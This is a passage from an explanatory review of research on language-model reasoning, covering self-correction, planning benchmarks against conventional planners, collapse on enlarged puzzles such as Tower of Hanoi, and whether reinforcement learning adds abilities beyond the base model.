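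On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its own answers once, and to 89.0% after it reviewed them twice. Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the known answers to stop the review once the model was correct, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. When the review was stopped this way, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

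In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a person who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there.

A prompt like that presupposes an error, and the wording affected the results. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on 200 problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. The evidence that review didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, but they limited this to "current" models and ended their title with "yet".

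### o1 and longer problems

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early thinking model. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the same planning problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It also solved 37.3% of a new version that used random strings as names and could not have been in its training data. Earlier models had scored zero on that version.

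The improvement did not carry over to larger problems. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. The fall was steeper than compounding errors alone would explain. Even if every short problem had needed only two steps, a constant error rate per step would have left the model solving 64% of 40-step problems. Each step probably became harder as the number of blocks grew. The team also suspected that a limit on the length of the model's reasoning hurt its performance.

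o1-preview was also poor at recognizing when no plan existed. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all of the team's 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds or more and cost $42 per 100 problems.

In 2023, Jeremy Howard named graph coloring and stacking problems as examples of what language models could not do. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that o1-mini solved 96% of a set of coloring problems, compared with 16% for GPT-4. On harder graphs with 20 points, the larger o1-preview solved 64%.

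The same study put o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier. Within seven rounds, success rose from 23.6% to 98.2% on the long Blocksworld problems. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. Much of that gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. If all the long Blocksworld problems were equally hard, seven independent attempts with a perfect judge would succeed about 85% of the time. Either way, an external verifier still made a large difference to a reasoning model in late 2024.

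### Frontier models against conventional planners

A year later the results looked very different. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the standard test and 20 in the harder set given to o1-preview. Each model received the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The models had no tools, and VAL graded only the finished plans, so no verifier helped the models while they planned.

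The conventional planners included LAMA, the usual baseline in this kind of study, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. Each had 30 minutes per problem. A 2026 revision of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
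| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA on planning problems with ordinary names, but its score fell by a quarter when the names were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by only 6%. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, and a single illegal step would have made it invalid.

Recognizing familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's high score on the renamed problems. Its written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, it often recognized the puzzle from its structure despite the random names. It never did so in the other four. If recognition explained the score, renaming should have hurt Gemini much more in those four. But Gemini solved seven fewer problems after renaming in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains where it often recognized the puzzle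 and from 141 to 134 in the others.

The models' lead varied by domain. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The planners ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics chips. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners are still well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

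These problems also state every rule in advance, which the tasks given to agents seldom do. In their review of agent studies up to 2026, Albayaydh and colleagues list failures to plan and to satisfy constraints as one of six recurring clusters. A model that can solve a fully specified problem may still plan badly when it has to discover the constraints as it goes.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

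Some of the improvement came from training models to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct experiment, SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse when it tried to correct itself, as had the models that Huang and colleagues tested. Its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

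Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate collected examples of successful corrections. The best version improved by only 1.8 percentage points between attempts. The model mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. It also learned to fix the mistakes in the collected examples, which differed from the ones it made after training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also failed. A model can earn full reward either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

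SCoRe changed the training in two ways. A first stage rewarded good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to the original model's, so that there were still errors to correct. A second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With an illustrative α of 2, the rewards are:

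| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| right | right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The scheme now penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one and gives no reward for repeating a wrong answer. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, so the scheme did not visibly encourage deliberate errors on the first attempt, even though it rewards a corrected error more than two right answers.

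Accuracy on the second attempt was 64.4%, 4.4 points higher than on the first. Previously, a second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. In one problem, the model first wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Told only that there might be an error, it found the correct remainder, 3, on its second attempt. During training, a program compared answers with the known solutions, but the model had no such help in the test.

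The effect was modest. The model fixed about one in seven of its wrong answers, and most of its overall improvement came from better first attempts. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts shrank to 2.6 points. After SCoRe training, another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was 12.2 points more accurate on its second attempt at a set of programming problems than on its first, up from 3.0 points before training.

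### Backtracking that nobody asked for

SCoRe rewarded correction explicitly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that a model had begun to reconsider its working without any reward for doing so. The model, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. For each question it made 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward r with those of the group:

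A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all follow the format, each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that include a check reach the right answer more often, checking becomes more common, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on it.

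Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000.

The accuracy gain is solid evidence that the training worked, but the word counts are weaker evidence that the model checked its work. The model's answers grew much longer, and longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" spiked. A "wait" also doesn't show that a real check followed. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, argues that written reasoning improves performance without having a meaning readers can rely on. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment by the group in which replacing a model's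 correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal task.

A better test of self-correction is to plant an error partway through a model's reasoning and see how the model responds. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* and found that a range of open models often noticed and fixed the error. Some of these models had no special training in long reasoning, so such training probably strengthened an ability that already existed in some form. Huang and colleagues may have missed this ability because they asked for a review only after the model had committed to an answer.

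Agents still have difficulty checking their work after finishing it. In 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, even GPT-5 did slightly worse after checking a failed attempt than when it started from scratch.

### Did the verifier move into training?

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) did not regard the new models as a refutation. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* pointed out that developers had trained these models on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. The model proposes answers, a verifier marks them right or wrong, and training makes right answers more likely. The paper called this "train time LLM-Modulo". On this view, training builds the verifier's judgments into the model's weights, and the model proposes better answers but still can't reliably check them.

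This accurately describes how DeepSeek trained R1, and SCoRe also depended on an outside program to decide which answers were right. Both experiments are therefore consistent with another claim from the 2024 paper, that models cannot improve by generating plans, criticizing them unaided and training on the results.

Still, it is a large concession, because LLM-Modulo needs a verifier for every kind of problem each time someone uses the system, while a trained model needs one only during training. What the model learns may also transfer to problems that have no verifier. R1's reasoning rewards came from mathematics, programming and logic, yet it solved 97% of the small Blocksworld problems and 43% of the renamed ones. That suggests some transfer, though similar puzzles may have been in its training data. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training as compiling reasoning into retrieval,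 and they expect models to fail on problems much larger than those they trained on. Plans of more than a thousand steps are hard to reconcile with that prediction, but the question remains open because the companies have not published the sizes of their training problems.

### Verdict

The claim that language models cannot plan proved false. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more new problems than a competition-winning planner, and nearly as many when the names in the problems were replaced with random ones. The same result refuted Howard's version of the claim, although he had made an exception for problems that resembled a model's training. Huang and colleagues correctly reported that the models of 2023 struggled to improve their answers without feedback, and they did not predict that this weakness would last. SCoRe later trained a model to improve its answers without feedback, so it was a mistake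 to read their result as a permanent limit.

Kambhampati's group claimed in 2024 that models cannot plan without an external verifier. That claim, as stated, also proved wrong, because the models in the planning comparison had no verifier while they worked. Whether a model could learn to plan without any automatic check during training is a separate question, and it is untested because the successful methods whose details are public all used one.

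The claim that models cannot guarantee correctness still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and only an outside check could reliably tell its valid plans from its invalid ones. LAMA, a conventional planner, failed on 156, so it doesn't guarantee a solution either, but any plan it returns is valid under the rules it was given. When one bad plan could do serious damage, the model's lack of such a guarantee remains a good reason to check its plans with a verifier.

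## Collapse on longer puzzles and limits from complexity theory

A model that solves a small planning problem may fail on a larger one with the same rules. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups argued that such failures would persist and that accuracy collapses once a problem exceeds a certain size. One group based its argument on arithmetic, another on puzzles, and the third on complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires.

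### Multiplication as a graph

To multiply 7 by 49 on paper, you first work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you work out 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which goes in front of the 3 to make 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws calculations like this as *computation graphs*, in which each number is a point and arrows lead to it from the numbers used to produce it. The depth of the graph is its longest chain of dependent operations, which here is four: multiply, carry, add, join. Larger numbers make deeper and wider graphs.

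GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. To test whether lack of practice was the cause, the team trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, holding back a fifth of the problems up to a chosen size for testing. GPT-3 solved nearly all the held-back problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. It still failed on them when trained on fully written-out working or for much longer.

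Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of applying a method. The partial calculations needed for problems a model got right had appeared much more often in its training data than those needed for problems it got wrong. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working, which suggests that the model had partly remembered the answers. This is good evidence about GPT-3, but it is correlational, and none of the models tested had gone through the reinforcement learning that later produced thinking models.

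The group also derived a limit. Suppose a calculation applies the same operation again and again, the model gets each application wrong with probability ε, and a wrong value leads back to the right one with probability c. As the calculation grows, the probability of a correct answer falls quickly towards a value no higher than

c / (c + ε)

Miranda's two-state chain gives the same expression, but Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is far smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck. With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, long calculations succeed at most 1% of the time, compared with 91% in Miranda's chain when the chance of recovery is 10%. The predicted decay therefore depends on the assumption that models recover from errors only by luck.

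### Four puzzles at Apple

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested thinking models, whose training was supposed to encourage that kind of checking. They chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the best known, Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

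| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where the models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 8 disks, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each color, 24 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
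| Blocks World | Rebuild stacks of n blocks in a new order | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and R1 could each write up to 64,000 tokens. Every model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared thinking models with versions that answered directly, giving both the same total number of tokens. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, and both failed completely on large ones. In its written reasoning, Claude often found a correct solution to easy puzzles early and then kept exploring wrong ones, while on the hardest puzzles it tended to settle on an early mistake.

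As puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, despite having plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the study as further evidence that language models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data.

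### Which replies hold

Within days Alex Lawsen published a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus had written. Lawsen argued that the models had reached limits on the length of their answers. In one replication, a model broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". But the limit was too high to explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before that point and suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write. That doesn't explain the illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

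Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

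Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was right. In the original study, Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed those cases in a revision, but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable, so the error exaggerated the failure but didn't cause it. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, which makes the puzzle much easier. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

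Another reply was that the models had learned how to solve the puzzles and failed only at writing out the moves. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, a task of 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy over a small number of trials. The blogger Sean Goedecke argued that supplying the algorithm in the prompt gives a model no new information, because the method for Tower of Hanoi appears all over the training data.

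Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying an algorithm didn't help on the less familiar Checker Jumping either. However, the algorithm they supplied was a backtracking search, which tries each legal move and retreats from dead ends. It doesn't identify the right move, so following it by hand could take far more work than carrying out the solution. The test is therefore weak evidence that models cannot carry out a method they have been given.

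### How small errors produce a cliff

The Hanoi result is stronger evidence of trouble with execution, the same trouble that Sinha and colleagues isolated with their running sums. It doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If it made errors at a constant rate, that would mean an accuracy of about 99.33% per move, with these results at other sizes:

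| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. Success can therefore drop sharply as disks are added, even when the model is equally accurate on every move. R1 did collapse at nine disks.

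*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a more careful version of this argument. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorized answer would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve matched the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate. The same pattern appeared on a number problem from Dziri and colleagues' study, even with detailed instructions in the prompt.

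A constant error rate can't explain everything Apple saw. With a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle, but Claude sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The drop in reasoning on larger puzzles may be part of the cause, since a model that reasons less will probably make more errors per move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini also wrote less per request once the puzzle was too large for it, even though each request was for the same few moves. The length of the full answer is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the drop.

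### A million moves, one at a time

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting each one before the next move should prevent it. In November 2025 a team led from Cognizant AI Lab did this with a system called MAKER, which produced the million-move Hanoi solution mentioned earlier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes the system's three parts.

The first is the division into tiny subtasks. Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-thinking model, received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the model never saw a long record of its own work. It replied with one move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next call.

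The second part is voting. For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the votes came in as A, A, B, A, A, then A would win by four to one. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, there is only one rival answer, and the votes are independent. The probability of choosing correctly with a required lead of k is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

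At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the model showed on short replies, the chance of finishing 1,048,575 moves with no errors is effectively zero without voting. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance rises to about 35%, and with a lead of three it rises to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

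The third part discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. The software rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The team had found that the error rate rose to around 10% past about 700 tokens, and that badly formatted replies often came from confused reasoning. Such replies were also more likely to repeat the same mistake, which voting can't correct. Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

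MAKER was a scaffold around a model that received no extra training. Its success is therefore evidence only against the claim that any system built on language models must break down after a few hundred dependent steps.

The method also needs every step to be easy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried it on Checker Jumping, giving the models a simple winning strategy and no tools. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few, and on those steps voting selected the wrong move. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

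On these hard steps, the model usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves whenever the first votes disagreed, and combined forecasts made from neighboring positions. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 checkers of each color from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's with 15 from zero to 100%. The method is another scaffold, but it shows that a model can fail a puzzle completely because of a few copying errors.

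### Later models without a scaffold

There is less evidence about later models working alone, and it is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than half. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

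Those results show that a drop still occurs, but Utsho and colleagues infer more from its shape than it supports. They reasoned that a model with a real method would get worse gradually, whereas one relying on rough patterns would fail abruptly. But a real method with a small, constant error rate also fails abruptly when each increase in size doubles the number of steps, as in the Hanoi table above. They also defined the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that anything special happens there.

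However, newer models handle longer problems before their accuracy drops. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the three-pair River Crossing puzzle that had defeated most of the models Apple tested. Without tools, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the planning comparison and carried out more than 2,000 additions in one answer. The models Apple tested typically made their first mistake about 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle. The tasks differ, so these figures don't measure the progress exactly.

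### A fixed amount of computation

The third argument for a ceiling is theoretical. A transformer compares the tokens in its input with one another, so processing N tokens takes about N² × d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. For a given input length, the number of operations is the same however hard the question is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) measured this on a small Llama model, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

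They concluded that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more computation than this. Under their theorem, a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task needing n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They also count right answers reached by accident as hallucinations. The proof relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that a computer can solve more problems when given enough extra time.

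Sikka and Sikka applied the same reasoning to agents that check each other's work. In their example, confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, far more than a model could process. That figure assumes brute force, while dynamic programming, a standard technique, needs roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities.

One of the paper's main examples doesn't exceed the budget either. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt must contain both tables, so N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. A model may still get the answer wrong, but the operation count doesn't show that it must.

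The larger problem is that the limit applies to processing a given text, while a model produces its answer over many tokens. If it writes T tokens after a prompt of N, the total is about (N + T)² × d operations, and N doesn't determine T. A hard problem can therefore receive more computation than an easy one of the same length. Sikka and Sikka doubted that reasoning tokens would help. They argued that the operation behind each token is still limited, that a single step of the task may exceed that limit, and that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks.

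The first reason fails for any task that divides into simple steps, as every ordinary algorithm does. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only a restricted class of problems, because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. They also proved that transformers that write intermediate steps can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. This result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Dziri and colleagues likewise noted that transformers could in theory solve all their tasks, although the models they tested failed.

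The second reason concerns a practical limit on output length. A 20-disk Hanoi solution would take about 10 million tokens at Lawsen's rate, too many for the models of 2025 to write in one answer. An agent can avoid the problem by writing and running a program, since the computer running it isn't bound by the model's token limit. The 15-disk programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens each, and an agent needs only a command line to run them.

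Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools, comparing the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is a reasonable way to study what a model can do in its own text. However, Sikka and Sikka's theorem explicitly covers agents, which routinely run code. Some problems remain out of reach even for agents that run code, because every known method takes exponential time, but this limits conventional software too.

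### Verdicts

Thinking models did fail on solvable puzzles well within their output limits, and an independent team found the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, newer models still fail past some size, but they can solve much larger puzzles before they do, so the verdict on the collapse is *moved*. The decay that Dziri and colleagues predicted has moved in the same way, because later models deliberately correct their errors.

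The claim that the collapse revealed a fundamental barrier has not held up. Later models, still trained largely by reinforcement learning, solved puzzles longer than those at which the models Apple tested had failed, and small execution errors account for much of the original pattern. It remains unclear whether these models learn general methods. Utsho and colleagues found poor transfer between puzzles, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

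Sikka and Sikka's claim about agents also failed, because it treats the computation in a single pass over a text as if it were all the computation an agent can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem still holds, but it applies to models that answer without intermediate steps, and agents work by taking such steps.

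## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Training may never find the weights that would solve a problem, even if they exist. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as developers then practised it, makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally, but adds almost nothing to the set of problems it can solve. The base model would then set the ceiling, so if it could never make a certain kind of repair to a program, this training would not teach it to.

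The proposed cause is that rewards can only strengthen attempts the model makes. Programs that taught themselves Go could start from random moves, because each turn offers a few hundred at most. The language models in the study choose each token from more than 100,000, so random text would practically never earn a reward. Training has to start from what the base model tends to write, and attempts that differ greatly from that are usually nonsense.

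### Counting what a model can solve

Testing the claim requires a measure of what a model can solve at all, as well as how often it succeeds. The usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Making only k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

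Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those with only failures. If two of ten attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to pick five of them, and 56 of those contain no correct attempt. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

A trained model can score higher than its base model on this measure at k = 1 but lower at large k. For example, on an invented benchmark of ten problems with 100 attempts at each, the base model might get five attempts right on every problem, while the trained model gets 80 right on each of six problems and none on the other four.

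| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 42% | 60% |
| 50 | 97% | 60% |

The trained model is more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the problems when each model gets more than 17 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Each pair answered the same prompts without tools, so differences in scaffolding can't explain the results. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained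 version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

The gap grew as training went on. The group trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
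| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, was the exception. A distilled model beat its base model at every k. This fits the proposed cause, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the weaker one would not have found.

Yue and colleagues wrote only about "current" methods. They suggested that longer training, better exploration or practice on tasks with many turns might add abilities the base model lacked, and other groups have since tried all three.

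### Longer and broader training

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project tried longer training on more varied problems. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours. Like many recipes, ProRL penalized the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty steadies training but also ties the model to its starting point, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a more recent copy. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL extended what the model could solve on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others.

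*The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including NVIDIA researchers, reported less favorable results. It compared two ProRL models with their starting model question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to luck, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will still fail in 37% of runs of that many attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

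On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model, and reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

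Training can make a model lose correct solutions because the probabilities of its answers must add up to one. When rewards make some answers more likely, others become less likely, including correct ones that didn't come up in that round of training. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the risk arises on problems where the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives a different one.

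A pass-or-fail reward provides little information, and under DeepSeek's scheme of scoring attempts against their group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, in each of three rounds. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions make the method partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already excluded from their claim.

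Making more attempts per problem also helps, and it doesn't require a teacher. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, but a group of 512 does so 40% of the time. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised the number from 16 to 512 for a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, so the plateau had come at least partly from the training recipe. Researchers have fitted curves to such gains to try to find out whether they have some higher limit.

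Two studies from 2026 found that training first expands the range of problems a model can solve, then either narrows that range or only makes the model more reliable within it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt and found that a fair share became solvable during ordinary training. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256, while training on easier ones could lower it. The average can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems, because continued training on easy problems makes it lose other solutions.

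In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model, about thirty times the size of the largest model Yue and colleagues tested. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Part of the early rise may have come from learning to lay out an answer, since the base model seldom wrote down its steps. Tang and colleagues say that training first "discovers" reasoning patterns that were dormant in the base model, and that the base model's knowledge remains a rigid upper bound. But no experiment could contradict that bound if any ability that appears in training counts as having been dormant.

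### Lucky guesses and long tasks

Pass@k also gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model that guesses after partial work should do better.

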